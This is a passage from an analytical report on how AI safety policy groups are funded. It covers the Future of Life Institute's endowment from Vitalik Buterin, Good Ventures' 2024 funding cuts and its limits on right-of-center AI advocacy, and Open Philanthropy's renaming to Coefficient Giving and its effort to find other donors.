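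The policy leaves FLI with one awkward connection to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, who led the 2021 investment in the company. Tallinn has been on FLI's board since it began and has given it money. FLI says he votes as one of five directors and is subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as the others. That is a fair answer about procedure, but critics could still link FLI to Anthropic through Tallinn, without relying on Buterin.

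Most critics have added Buterin to the existing list of donors. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the money behind "AI doom" groups to a small circle of donors in effective altruism: Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. Adding a fourth fortune to such a list makes the circle look bigger and richer, which doesn't help anyone hoping to show that the funding is diverse. It also associates Buterin with Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster who also worked in cryptocurrency.

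The donors made their money separately, but there is some basis for describing them as a circle. *How Effective Altruists Influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate $1 Billion*, a post on the movement's own forum, credits effective altruists with encouraging Buterin to sell his joke coins and give away the proceeds. The account is second-hand, since the writer had no connection to the people involved, and its main example is Covid relief in India. But Buterin also gave to GiveWell, which had advised Moskovitz and Tuna from the start.

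In June 2026, the New York Post reported on a study by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. The article described a "tight network of donors" with Coefficient Giving at its center and named FLI among the recipients of their money. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the article "deceptive even for them". That complaint is justified in FLI's case, because Open Philanthropy's known grants come to less than 0.3 percent of what FLI raised through 2021, and Lightcone has supplied nearly all of FLI's income since 2024. Having a separate donor gave FLI a good rebuttal to the claim that it belongs to Moskovitz, but this didn't prevent the claim from being made.

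### Buterin's complaint about FLI

Buterin wrote his March 2026 post because people kept linking him to FLI's policies. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* quotes the opening, in which he said he wanted to explain his connection to FLI and where he agreed and disagreed with it. He did not see the donation as an endorsement of everything FLI does, or as giving him a say in its decisions.

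He wrote that when he gave the tokens, FLI had shown him a plan that covered all the major risks, including biotechnology and nuclear weapons, along with work on peace and on helping people reason better. FLI later went through "an internal pivot", he wrote, and made cultural and political action its main method. By his account, FLI argued that AGI was approaching fast and that someone had to counter the lobbying budgets of the large AI companies.

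FLI's accounts partly support his claim. Advertising and outreach became a major expense, but FLI still spent far more on grants, some of which fund research.

FLI's approach to preventing engineered pandemics relies on building safeguards into AI models and the machines that make biological material, so that both refuse dangerous requests. He called this "very fragile" because people can trick a model into complying or retrain it until it does. He feared that people who saw the safeguards failing would want to ban open-source AI, and then want one supposedly good company to dominate the world. He also argued that governments that restrict a dangerous technology usually exempt their own security agencies, which are often a source of the danger.

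FLI might reasonably answer that it has never asked for one company to win and refuses money from all of them. Buterin's argument is about where a policy tends to lead, so it doesn't depend on what FLI intends. He returned to the theme in a December 2026 essay, reported in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. He attacked a proposal for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead, and called instead for open access to models and international oversight.

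CoinDesk's headline said that he regrets the gift, but the article does not quote him saying so. He was also "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration because it "unites conservatives, progressives and libertarians, America, Europe and China", and he approved of FLI's research on preventing AI from concentrating power.

He had raised his concerns with FLI privately on "several occasions" before he published them. FLI says he has "no formal or informal role in our decision-making". This is unusually good evidence on the question of common direction, because outsiders can usually only guess whether a funder's wishes shaped a grantee's work. Here, FLI's largest donor told it that he disliked its strategy, and it carried on.

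### An endowment compared with yearly grants

If Buterin had been giving FLI $45 million a year, his objections would probably have ended the arrangement or led FLI to soften its campaigns to keep him. A living donor can leave a line of work quickly, as Good Ventures did in 2024. Once a donor has handed over the money, the recipient keeps it even if the donor has second thoughts, the donor's family or company comes under pressure, or a hostile committee tries to frighten the donor away.

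The same protection makes it harder for outsiders to correct a mistake. Open Philanthropy put its doubts about MIRI and CSET in writing when it funded them, and both groups knew they would have to ask for more money later. FLI's leaders answer to a five-person board that includes Aguirre himself. If Buterin is right that the safeguards FLI favors won't work, no funder can make FLI reconsider.

Independent accountants audit FLI's books, and FLI posts its tax return and files its accounts with the German parliament's lobby register. Auditors check whether the figures are right, but they don't judge whether an advertising campaign was worth $8 million. The 2025 accounts also disclose that FLI paid one board member $470,826 through its payroll and another $333,185 in consulting fees. Paying an executive who sits on the board is ordinary, but an outside funder would probably ask about consulting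 fees to a director. Lightcone's president and treasurer have a family relationship, according to its 2022 tax filing. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, but a small group of people decides how to spend the money, and some of them are paid from it.

A large gift also leaves the political weakness mostly intact. FLI's money still has a single, memorable origin in Shiba Inu, a dog-themed cryptocurrency from a very young industry with a poor reputation. The cash came from people who bought the tokens on the open market, many of whom must have lost money later. Critics can use that against FLI for as long as the fund lasts, whatever Buterin now thinks.

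Other AI safety policy groups could not have copied FLI. Buterin thought he was giving up to $25 million, but FLI got about twenty times as much. A donor who knows that a gift is worth half a billion dollars will usually want conditions, a board seat or payment in stages. FLI's independence from Buterin came partly from its unexpected success in selling the tokens.

### FLI as a funder of other groups

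FLI gave $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2025, more than half of its spending that year and up from $9.9 million in 2023. By comparison, SFF gave $35 million in 2025. FLI's grants also cover nuclear war and other subjects, so its total for AI alone is lower, but it has become one of the few funders besides Coefficient Giving from which an AI policy group can seek large grants.

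Kindora lists several recipients from 2024, including Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI laws; Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI; the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI; and The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. Another is the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which atomic scientists founded in 1945. FAS ran an 18-month project with FLI on how AI affects nuclear weapons and other global risks, bringing together people from government, industry and universities.

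These groups depend on FLI to different degrees, and Kindora's profile does not give the size of each grant. FAS and The Elders existed long before FLI had money to give and would survive without it. A young campaign group has fewer alternatives, and a single FLI grant could be a large part of its budget. Such a group is independent of Moskovitz but is exposed to FLI's problems, including the possibility that FLI will run out of money.

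FLI's leaders also fund projects connected to themselves or to FLI. Lightcone gave about $8 million to the Improve the News Foundation, a news project that Tegmark started, and $1.9 million to the Beneficial AI Foundation, which FLI's accounts list as a related organisation. The half a dozen organisations named here all draw on the tokens that Buterin gave away in 2021.

Some of the money cannot be traced. Lightcone has sent more than $20 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds and also passed $6.5 million from unnamed donors to Horizon. No evidence connects the two sums, and the foundation handles money for a great many people, but public filings can't rule out a connection. Unless FLI publishes where Lightcone's money went, it cannot show that its grants and Moskovitz's always go to different groups.

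## Good Ventures narrows what it will fund, 2024 to 2025

The Future of Life Institute could ignore its largest donor's objections because it already had his money. Groups that depended on grants from Good Ventures lacked that protection, and in 2024 some of them lost their main funder. The cuts were small compared with the foundation's budget, and the grantees known to have lost funding did not work on policy in Washington. Good Ventures also declined, without announcing it, to fund some kinds of conservative advocacy on AI. This mattered more for AI policy than the cuts did, and it happened before Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

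### The announcement of June 2024

On 14 June 2024 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, posted an update from Good Ventures on the effective altruism movement's online forum. The foundation was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and by default would take on no new causes in the near term. Good Ventures estimated that the sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5 percent of its yearly grants and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It gave away about $579 million in 2023, so at that rate the cuts would be less than $30 million a year.

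The foundation said it was narrowing its funding because it had grown too fast. Each new cause took up its leaders' time, and it now wanted to focus on strategies they felt "more bought in" to.

Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise. He also called "such a high degree of reliance on one funder" a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, the part of Open Philanthropy's portfolio that includes AI. He argued that more donors would make funding more stable and save Good Ventures some of the time and energy it spent dealing with being so much larger than other funders.

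Open Philanthropy's staff lost some of their freedom to choose grants. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure said that Good Ventures had almost never rejected a grant the staff recommended before then. Berger now expected to set a higher bar for any grant that would need the attention of the foundation's leaders. Habryka predicted that most of the staff would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and he called the shift huge. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and said that whether the shift was huge was a judgement call.

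This weakened one answer to the network charge. Until June 2024, defenders could say that professional staff chose the grantees and that the couple who supplied the money had little time for detail. After that, the couple's own preferences plainly had more influence on the grants.

### Moskovitz's reasons

In a long discussion under Berger's post, Moskovitz repeatedly objected when readers summarised his position as fear of bad publicity. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all "more finite than capital". Even his remark about reducing the foundation's "attack surface" referred to attacks from effective altruists, who wanted to argue about every boundary he drew.

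He also felt responsible for what his money did. He had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust the movement by default, and he wrote that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. He no longer wanted to find "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then discover that he had paid for the platform. At first he had tried to remove individual grants, but he could not predict which ones he would regret, so he made broad cuts instead. Habryka thought the result was closer to a blacklist than to a change of priorities.

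Moskovitz was willing to bear some burdens as a funder, but not those that came with insect welfare. After thinking about it for a long time, he was still not convinced that insects deserved money ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about the cause take over. His example of a burden worth bearing was "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he described as a stressful side job that year. He did not say that this anxiety had caused any particular cut, but it seems to have left him with less patience for defending unusual grants.

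Good Ventures also stopped funding research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Moskovitz thought the question was legitimate, but he worried that funding it would make people believe AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. Habryka replied that a community trying to control such minds should ask whether they have moral value.

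Moskovitz hoped another donor would pay for the research and share the burden of defending it. One participant doubted that this would help, since a new donor might care less about the movement's reputation, and journalists would blame effective altruism anyway. This is a problem for anyone who wants more funders partly to improve the field's image, because a dominant donor can refuse to fund something embarrassing, but with many donors, one can fund it even if the rest refuse.

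He declined to explain specific decisions, saying that any extra detail would give critics more to attack. This silence made it harder for the grantees to find other donors. Berger had named only digital minds, and one reader asked how a potential donor to the other abandoned causes was supposed to learn that those causes needed money.

### Who lost money and what replaced it

Readers worked out for themselves much of the list of areas Good Ventures would no longer fund: digital minds, wild animal welfare, and the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, lost the funder behind much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the nonprofit's other projects in those areas had no secure replacement funding. Some money also arrived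 for research on digital minds, but without a long-term commitment.

Lightcone was the best-known AI-related group to lose funding. Habryka believed that many more of the field's older institutions could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy, including MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and Redwood Research, though he said he was unsure about Redwood. His list is an unreliable guide to what Good Ventures had ruled out. The Long-Term Future Fund was already separating from Open Philanthropy by agreement, and Redwood received a large grant in November 2025.

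Other donors filled some of the gaps. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran AI policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that Open Philanthropy's staff advised more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. He said they had helped move "tens of millions" of dollars from such donors in the previous year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently dropped. He did not name the organisations or say how much of their old income they recovered.

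### A large donor to Democrats

The "national political work" that worried Moskovitz had begun in 2016. That September he pledged $20 million to help elect Hillary Clinton and other Democrats. AFP's *Facebook co-founder gives $20mn to Clinton, Democrats* (2016) lists recipients including the Hillary Victory Fund, the activist group MoveOn.org and several nonpartisan voter registration efforts. He hoped to show Republicans that a campaign "built on fear and hostility" would drive people to act against them. The Forward's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats* reported that he eventually gave over $35 million and that party officials feared he would leave once Donald Trump was no longer a threat.

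Moskovitz kept supporting Democrats while Trump remained a threat to them. In the autumn of 2020 he gave at least $22 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*. A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate with the candidate. Schleifer (2024), in *DustinBucks* for the news site Puck, reported that Moskovitz had spent up to $100 million to defeat Trump in that election. Only about half of this was visible in public records, and the rest of the estimate came from unnamed sources.

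Moskovitz's giving continued at a similar level in 2024. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* (2025), which reproduces a ranking by the campaign finance group OpenSecrets, places him ninth with $50.7 million. He and Michael Bloomberg were the only donors in the top ten whom OpenSecrets classed as solidly Democratic. Meyers, in *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, ranks him second to Bloomberg among donors to Democrats. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he and another technology figure, the investor Reid Hoffman, had each given the party over $55 million in four years.

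None of this was Good Ventures' money, since charities may not support candidates. But Moskovitz's roles as philanthropist and political donor sometimes overlapped. Schleifer reported that Moskovitz and Biden first talked in February 2024, in a San Francisco hotel. The stated subject was AI safety, but Schleifer thought the meeting was also about whether Moskovitz and his wife would donate again. Soon afterwards, the couple gave Biden's campaign at least $929,000. Nothing in Schleifer's account suggests that Moskovitz asked for a policy in return, and Biden had signed his executive order on AI almost four months earlier. Still, the meeting gave critics a strong example of a link between AI safety money and the Democratic Party.

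Conservative outlets have used the connection ever since. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), a Fox News article from September, introduced Moskovitz as a "Dem megadonor".

### What Good Ventures declined to fund on the right

The June 2024 announcement did not mention AI policy work by conservative or Republican-leaning organisations. Habryka raised the subject publicly, writing that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. He argued that a policy group that depended on the money would then avoid Republicans for fear of losing all of it, and that the funder would unintentionally polarise AI policy.

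The leader of another organisation in the movement replied, "This is false," but gave no evidence. Someone else cited a grant to a conservative think tank in Norway, which Habryka reasonably dismissed because he had meant American politics.

Another participant found better counterexamples. Open Philanthropy had made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank that grew out of the libertarian movement. In 2021 it funded criminal justice work at the American Conservative Union, which runs the country's best-known conservative conference. These grants show that Open Philanthropy had no permanent objection to working with the right. They are weak evidence about AI policy in 2024, because they concerned other subjects and at least the 2021 grant came well before Good Ventures narrowed its giving.

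Habryka gave an OpenAI model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, and it found no right-leaning US policy organisations. This is weak evidence because the model did not classify politics reliably. In a follow-up search for left-leaning organisations, it appeared to count global health and animal charities.

He later described a narrower version of the problem. He accepted that Open Philanthropy would fund bipartisan groups such as the Horizon Institute, and that many of its staff wanted to fund more work on the right. But he suspected, though nobody has tested this, that Horizon's funding might be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, whereas a prominent Democrat doing the same would cause no trouble.

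Muehlhauser responded on 14 November 2024, nine days after the election. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risks from AI was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal. He called work that reached conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected" and said his team regularly recommended such opportunities "to several funders". A commenter called Jason pointed out that Muehlhauser had not said whether Good Ventures was one of them. Jason did not object to donors avoiding work that conflicted with their own values. But he argued that a funder that dominates a field should say which kinds of work it won't support, because people choose careers on the assumption that money will be available.

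Five days later, Muehlhauser disclosed that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, might move, and were "pretty far" from the blanket aversion that Habryka alleged. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, and Muehlhauser did not answer.

His statement shows that Good Ventures had set a limit before the election and that it covered some advocacy on AI policy, but it does not give the foundation's reason. Habryka attributes the limit to loyalty to the Democratic Party, which is plausible given Moskovitz's record but is an inference. One participant thought Moskovitz really objected to the racist views that some people in the rationalist community around LessWrong were willing to host, not to conservatives in general. Moskovitz's complaint about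 paying for a platform fits that explanation at least as well.

Good Ventures paid for Horizon fellows and many other grantees who regularly dealt with Republicans, and Muehlhauser expected them to do more of this after the election. A bipartisan group can brief a Republican senator, but it will usually find it harder than a conservative organisation would to persuade the senator's voters, donors and friends that AI safety is a conservative cause. Another critic of Open Philanthropy proposed asking, as a rough test of any group that calls itself bipartisan, what percentage of its staff is Republican.

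### Too little money or too few proposals

Muehlhauser thought the limit should hardly affect anyone's plans. He wrote that his team had been looking for right-of-center opportunities for years and lacked good proposals rather than money. Other donors had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars available for these opportunities. He invited anyone who wanted to start a right-of-center group to apply.

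Habryka didn't believe this. He thought earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had cut Muehlhauser off from most of the people who could do the work. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that were funded with some involvement from Open Philanthropy, and he thought its involvement was slightly harmful overall. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had simply not rated those projects highly.

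Muehlhauser and Habryka could both be right about what they had seen. A potential founder who hears that the field's largest donor dislikes conservative work may never write a proposal, and the funder's staff then see a shortage of proposals. People who never apply leave no record, so Muehlhauser's count of applications cannot rule this out, and Habryka cannot show how many founders gave up.

The substitute funding was also uncertain. Muehlhauser wrote that the other donors declined most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, although grantees often found a willing donor eventually. Groups on the political right had to persuade donors with varied tastes and much less to give, while groups that Good Ventures liked needed approval only from Good Ventures, which had rarely said no.

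This led to an argument over how much the other donors mattered. Habryka claimed that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser wrote that this was untrue, "including specifically for my team". Habryka offered to bet that the share for 2024 was above 90 percent if Open Philanthropy took credit only for gifts that would not have happened without it. He conceded that the share could be substantially lower in AI policy, which he knew less well.

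Muehlhauser answered with an example of a large shared project. Habryka estimated that outside donors were giving it about $20 million a year and credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million, compared with roughly $600 million a year from Good Ventures. By his method, Open Philanthropy would have needed about three such projects every year to reduce Good Ventures' share to 95 percent.

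Habryka's figure of 95 percent was probably close for all causes together. If the "tens of millions" that Muehlhauser had mentioned were $30 million, Good Ventures would still have supplied more than 90 percent of the total, even with the shared project counted in full. But most of the $600 million went to causes such as global health, so that share is a poor guide to AI funding. In an overview of AI safety funding, McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024. If the other donors gave $20 million more, Good Ventures' share would be about three-quarters. Muehlhauser had reason to reject 95 percent for his own team, but a conservative group still had good reason to worry about losing access to the largest source of funding.

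### Whether grantees could criticize the donor

The two men also disagreed about how freely grantees could speak. In his first post, Muehlhauser wrote that his team had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. Grantees often argued for opposite policies. He wrote that his staff spent almost no time promoting particular policies, and that most of their AI money had gone to training people and to basic research.

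Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but guessed that Good Ventures was much less so. He thought that publicly criticizing Good Ventures or Moskovitz could affect whether a group got a grant, and was riskier than criticizing Open Philanthropy. If so, Moskovitz was influencing what grantees said without instructing them, which would support a mild version of the claim that he directs them.

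In January 2025 Muehlhauser posted about thirty examples of Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies. Habryka pointed out that the list mistakenly included two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. It seems that even the funder's own staff could mistake people with similar views for grantees. The other examples are good evidence against the idea that the grantees work for the AI industry, but they don't show whether the same people felt free to criticize Moskovitz.

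Moskovitz provided the most useful evidence on that question when he accepted, in the June discussion, that his decisions were having "a chilling effect". He was relying on Habryka's description of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, and he wrote that he had not intended this effect and would try to reduce it. His admission was about the people who recommend grants, not the think tanks that receive them, but recommenders who feel inhibited will probably pass over some groups before Good Ventures hears of them.

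### The cost with Republicans

Republicans won the White House and both houses of Congress in 2024, and few people at AI safety policy groups knew the winners well. Good Ventures was only part of the cause. According to Muehlhauser, most people working on AI policy, with or without his funder's support, were left of center and had better contacts on that side. Because of this weakness, the field needed Good Ventures, its main donor, to fund new organisations on the right, but Good Ventures had decided that it was the wrong funder for some of them.

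It is hard to say how much this changed policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and support from a few more conservative think tanks would probably not have saved an order so closely associated with his opponent. Habryka thought the order itself had made the subject partisan by mixing the risk of extinction with nearer-term and more politicised issues. He also suspected that years of quiet policy work had backfired, partly because the people doing it could not be open about their motives. Muehlhauser thought most concrete progress came from that kind of work, but he agreed that a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. After November 2024, any political will in Washington had to come largely from Republicans.

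The damage to the field's reputation is easier to see. In the year Moskovitz gave $50.7 million to political campaigns and committees, mainly on the Democratic side, his foundation was declining to fund some conservative work on AI. Open Philanthropy's own head of AI policy grants confirmed that the donor avoided part of the conservative camp. That is stronger evidence of his influence than anything in the reporting on the Horizon fellowships, where critics had to guess what fellows did in Senate offices. However, it concerns which groups he would fund, not what he told them to say.

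Good Ventures may have been right that it was not the right funder for conservative groups. Rivals could easily have attacked such a group for taking Moskovitz's money, and the group might have lost the trust of the people it was meant to persuade. Muehlhauser noted that some organisations can achieve more when other donors fund them. For the same reasons, a field that depends on one Democratic donor will struggle to build organisations that Republicans trust, whether or not he agrees to fund them.

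### The partial reversal of October 2025

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again willing to fund research on digital minds and was open to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy". Good Ventures would consider those policy recommendations case by case, and Open Philanthropy hoped to describe the limits more clearly later. Open Philanthropy did not regard the change as "a huge update" because it was by then working with more outside donors.

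The phrase "a wider range" suggests that Good Ventures had already been accepting some right-of-center recommendations, as Muehlhauser had implied, and that it still expected to refuse others. Open Philanthropy did not explain why the foundation had changed its mind, name a right-of-center grantee, or give an amount, and the public grant databases do not sort recipients by politics. The update shows that Good Ventures was more willing to consider right-of-center groups, but not that any received a grant.

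Moskovitz's relations with Habryka evidently improved as well, since he later helped fund Habryka's Lightcone Commons. Grantees could welcome both changes, but both showed again that their prospects depended on one couple's views.

The most visible campaign for Republican support in 2026 came from a different group, Public First Action. In July it announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). This was roughly as much as the whole pool of money Muehlhauser had described in 2024, if "millions (maybe tens of millions)" meant an amount near the middle of that range. The project suggests that someone had by then found conservative work worth funding on a large scale, although growing public concern about AI had also made the work easier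 to design.

A super PAC called Defending Our Values was already supporting Republican candidates. It spent heavily in House primaries in Texas and spent about $250,000 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First PAC, a bipartisan committee, gave it $300,000 and gave $740,000 to a sister committee that backs Democrats. Defending Our Values also reported gifts of $1,000 to $100,000 from a few individuals, some of whom worked at Anthropic.

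## The change of name and the search for other donors, 2025 to 2026

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would consider funding more right-of-center groups. The next day it appealed to other philanthropists to fund AI safety. Seven weeks later it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and opened all its programmes to outside donors. Those donors gave more than $200 million in 2025, but most of the outside money has gone to global health, and Good Ventures' own AI grants have since grown to about $1 billion a year.

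### The case for more donors

Open Philanthropy argued in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that the source of funding matters more in policy work than in most charity. A bed net protects a child no matter who bought it, but a senator's staff may discount a think tank's advice because of who funds it. Right-of-center groups therefore do better with recognizably right-of-center donors, and groups working on European policy do better with European donors.

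Many of Open Philanthropy's leading grantees wanted to get less than half of their income from any single source, such as Good Ventures. Such a limit works like a matching grant, because each dollar a group raises elsewhere lets it accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches. It told potential donors that it could typically find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures chose to fund. It gave no calculation for this estimate, which was part of an appeal for money, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The grantees' goal was still modest, because a group that reaches the limit gets almost half its money from one couple.

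Open Philanthropy said it usually advised AI donors separately instead of pooling their money, so that grantees would have backers of their own. It was advising over 20 such donors, about as many as Luke Muehlhauser had reported a year earlier.

### What changed on 18 November

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) traces the change to the summer of 2024, when Naina Bajekal became the organisation's first communications director and began reviewing how it presented itself. In February 2025 its leaders considered rebuilding the website but keeping the name. They agreed to change the name if they found one they loved, and a naming agency then suggested "Coefficient", the mathematical term for a number that multiplies whatever is next to it.

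The main published reason for the change of name was that outsiders treated Open Philanthropy as another name for Good Ventures. Bajekal called this "a fair assumption given where we started, but not quite true anymore". People also confused the organisation with better-known ones, which Bajekal didn't name. The word "Open" referred partly to its early practice of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which it gave up because this became impractical as it grew.

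Coefficient Giving turned every programme, including the one on AI, into a multi-donor fund. Its staff manage each fund, which supports one cause and can take money from several philanthropists. The model was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning in poor countries. A donor who had been looking into environmental toxins suggested that fund, and twelve partners committed over $125 million to it. Each fund now has its own web page, which names the contributors who agree to be named and features some of its grants. These pages replaced a shared database.

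The mission, the criteria for choosing causes and the main donor stayed the same. Coefficient Giving expected its partnership with Good Ventures to "grow even more in the coming years". It also offered free advice to anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year.

Pooling donors' money fits badly with the previous month's advice, because a conservative think tank that needs a visibly conservative donor gains little from a grant out of a common fund, even if some of the money came from Republicans. Coefficient Giving kept a separate service for such cases, in which its staff list possible grants and the donor decides on each one.

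### Whether the new name answered political attack

Neither announcement mentions hostile reporting, Congress or the Trump administration. The dates rule out some political explanations. Staff saw the new name at a retreat in October 2025, so it can't have been a response to David Sacks's attack on AI safety donors that November. The review began before Republicans won the 2024 election, but after Politico's first reports on the network.

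According to Stanford PACS, Tuna said that Berger decided to change the name to mark the start of "an explicitly multidonor organization". The figures on outside giving make this believable. However, wanting to stop being mistaken for Good Ventures is partly about reputation. A Republican donor, for example, might be happy to take the organisation's advice but not to be seen joining Moskovitz's foundation. Political caution could therefore have contributed without anyone writing it down, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

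If the new name was meant to end the criticism, it failed. InfluenceWatch updated the name on its profile but still described the organisation as part of the couple's network. It added that Tuna had formed another nonprofit, Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024, and that the announcement of the new name did not mention this nonprofit. InfluenceWatch did not accuse it of anything. By June 2026, the Bull Moose Project's study of AI safety donors centred on Coefficient Giving.

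The change of name also puzzled friendlier readers. The blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the wiki entry *Coefficient Giving*, noted that the philosopher Maimonides praised anonymous charity. It joked that you deserve the same credit if you spend $5 billion on a great reputation and then "change your name so that nobody knows who you are anymore".

### How much other donors gave

Coefficient Giving reported over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this amount more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million, while total giving rose by over 50 percent to more than $1 billion. Dividing $1 billion by 1.5 gives a 2024 total of about $670 million. The shares below are approximate because nearly all the published figures are minimums.

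| Year | Total | From other donors | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $670 million (inferred) | Over $100 million | About 15% |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | Over $200 million | About 20% |
| 2026 | About $2 billion expected | Not published | Unknown |

The share from outside donors rose, but so did the amount from Moskovitz and Tuna, which went from roughly $570 million to $800 million. That increase was more than twice as large as the increase from all other donors. Coefficient Giving wrote in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by about half since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster.

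The $2 billion figure for 2026 comes from *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger for the news site Semafor. Outside donors would have to give $400 million to keep their share at 20 percent. If they gave the same amount as in 2025, their share would fall to 10 percent.

Two commitments already account for the whole $2 billion: $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in global health and more than $1 billion for AI. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the first as a joint decision with Good Ventures and a "one-off surge". The final total will therefore probably be higher than Berger's figure, with most of it coming from the same couple.

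### The outside share of AI grants

None of these percentages applies to AI. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025) reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. Tuna said most of these donors were not part of the effective altruism movement. They had joined largely to fight lead poisoning and similar problems.

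Coefficient Giving has not published what share of its AI grants came from outside donors, but the other figures imply a rough ceiling. If "mostly" means more than half, causes other than health together received less than about $150 million from outside donors. Even if all of that had gone to AI, it would have been at most about 29 percent of the $519 million the organisation committed to AI safety in 2024 and 2025. The outside share was probably much lower, since that money also had to cover farm animals, housing and economic growth.

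The evidence for 2026 is slight and comes from one recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, which a staff member published in May, six months after the change of name. The staff member expected about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures, "plus more" from dozens of other funders, some of whom could give billions. Asked why good organisations still lacked money, the staff member said that some were trying to diversify their funders and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money".

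Estimates for the whole field show somewhat less reliance on Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin* attributes $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the main funders gave in 2025 to Coefficient Giving, or nearly three-quarters. For 2026 it projects $1 billion out of about $1.8 billion, or 56 percent. These are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because the funders also give to each other.

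Most of the expected improvement comes from two funders. The bulletin projects that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, will grow from $60 million to $350 million, an estimate made by doubling the figure for its first six months. Longview is independent of Coefficient Giving, which supported it in its early years. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is projected to go from nothing to $250 million. One of OpenAI's co-founders runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, so its grants would give policy groups much the same problem as money from an AI company.

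In its October 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which its own $168 million would be only 22 to 37 percent. The estimate must be based on a much broader definition than other counts, since McAleese found only $111 million for the whole field in 2024, including government and company money.

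A group with many supporters can still get most of its money from one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, CSET and others had committed funds to the research nonprofit. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the record of a $28,675,000 grant made in September 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. If the total was close to $30 million, that grant made up about 95 percent of it. CSET had itself received most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

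### Much larger AI grants

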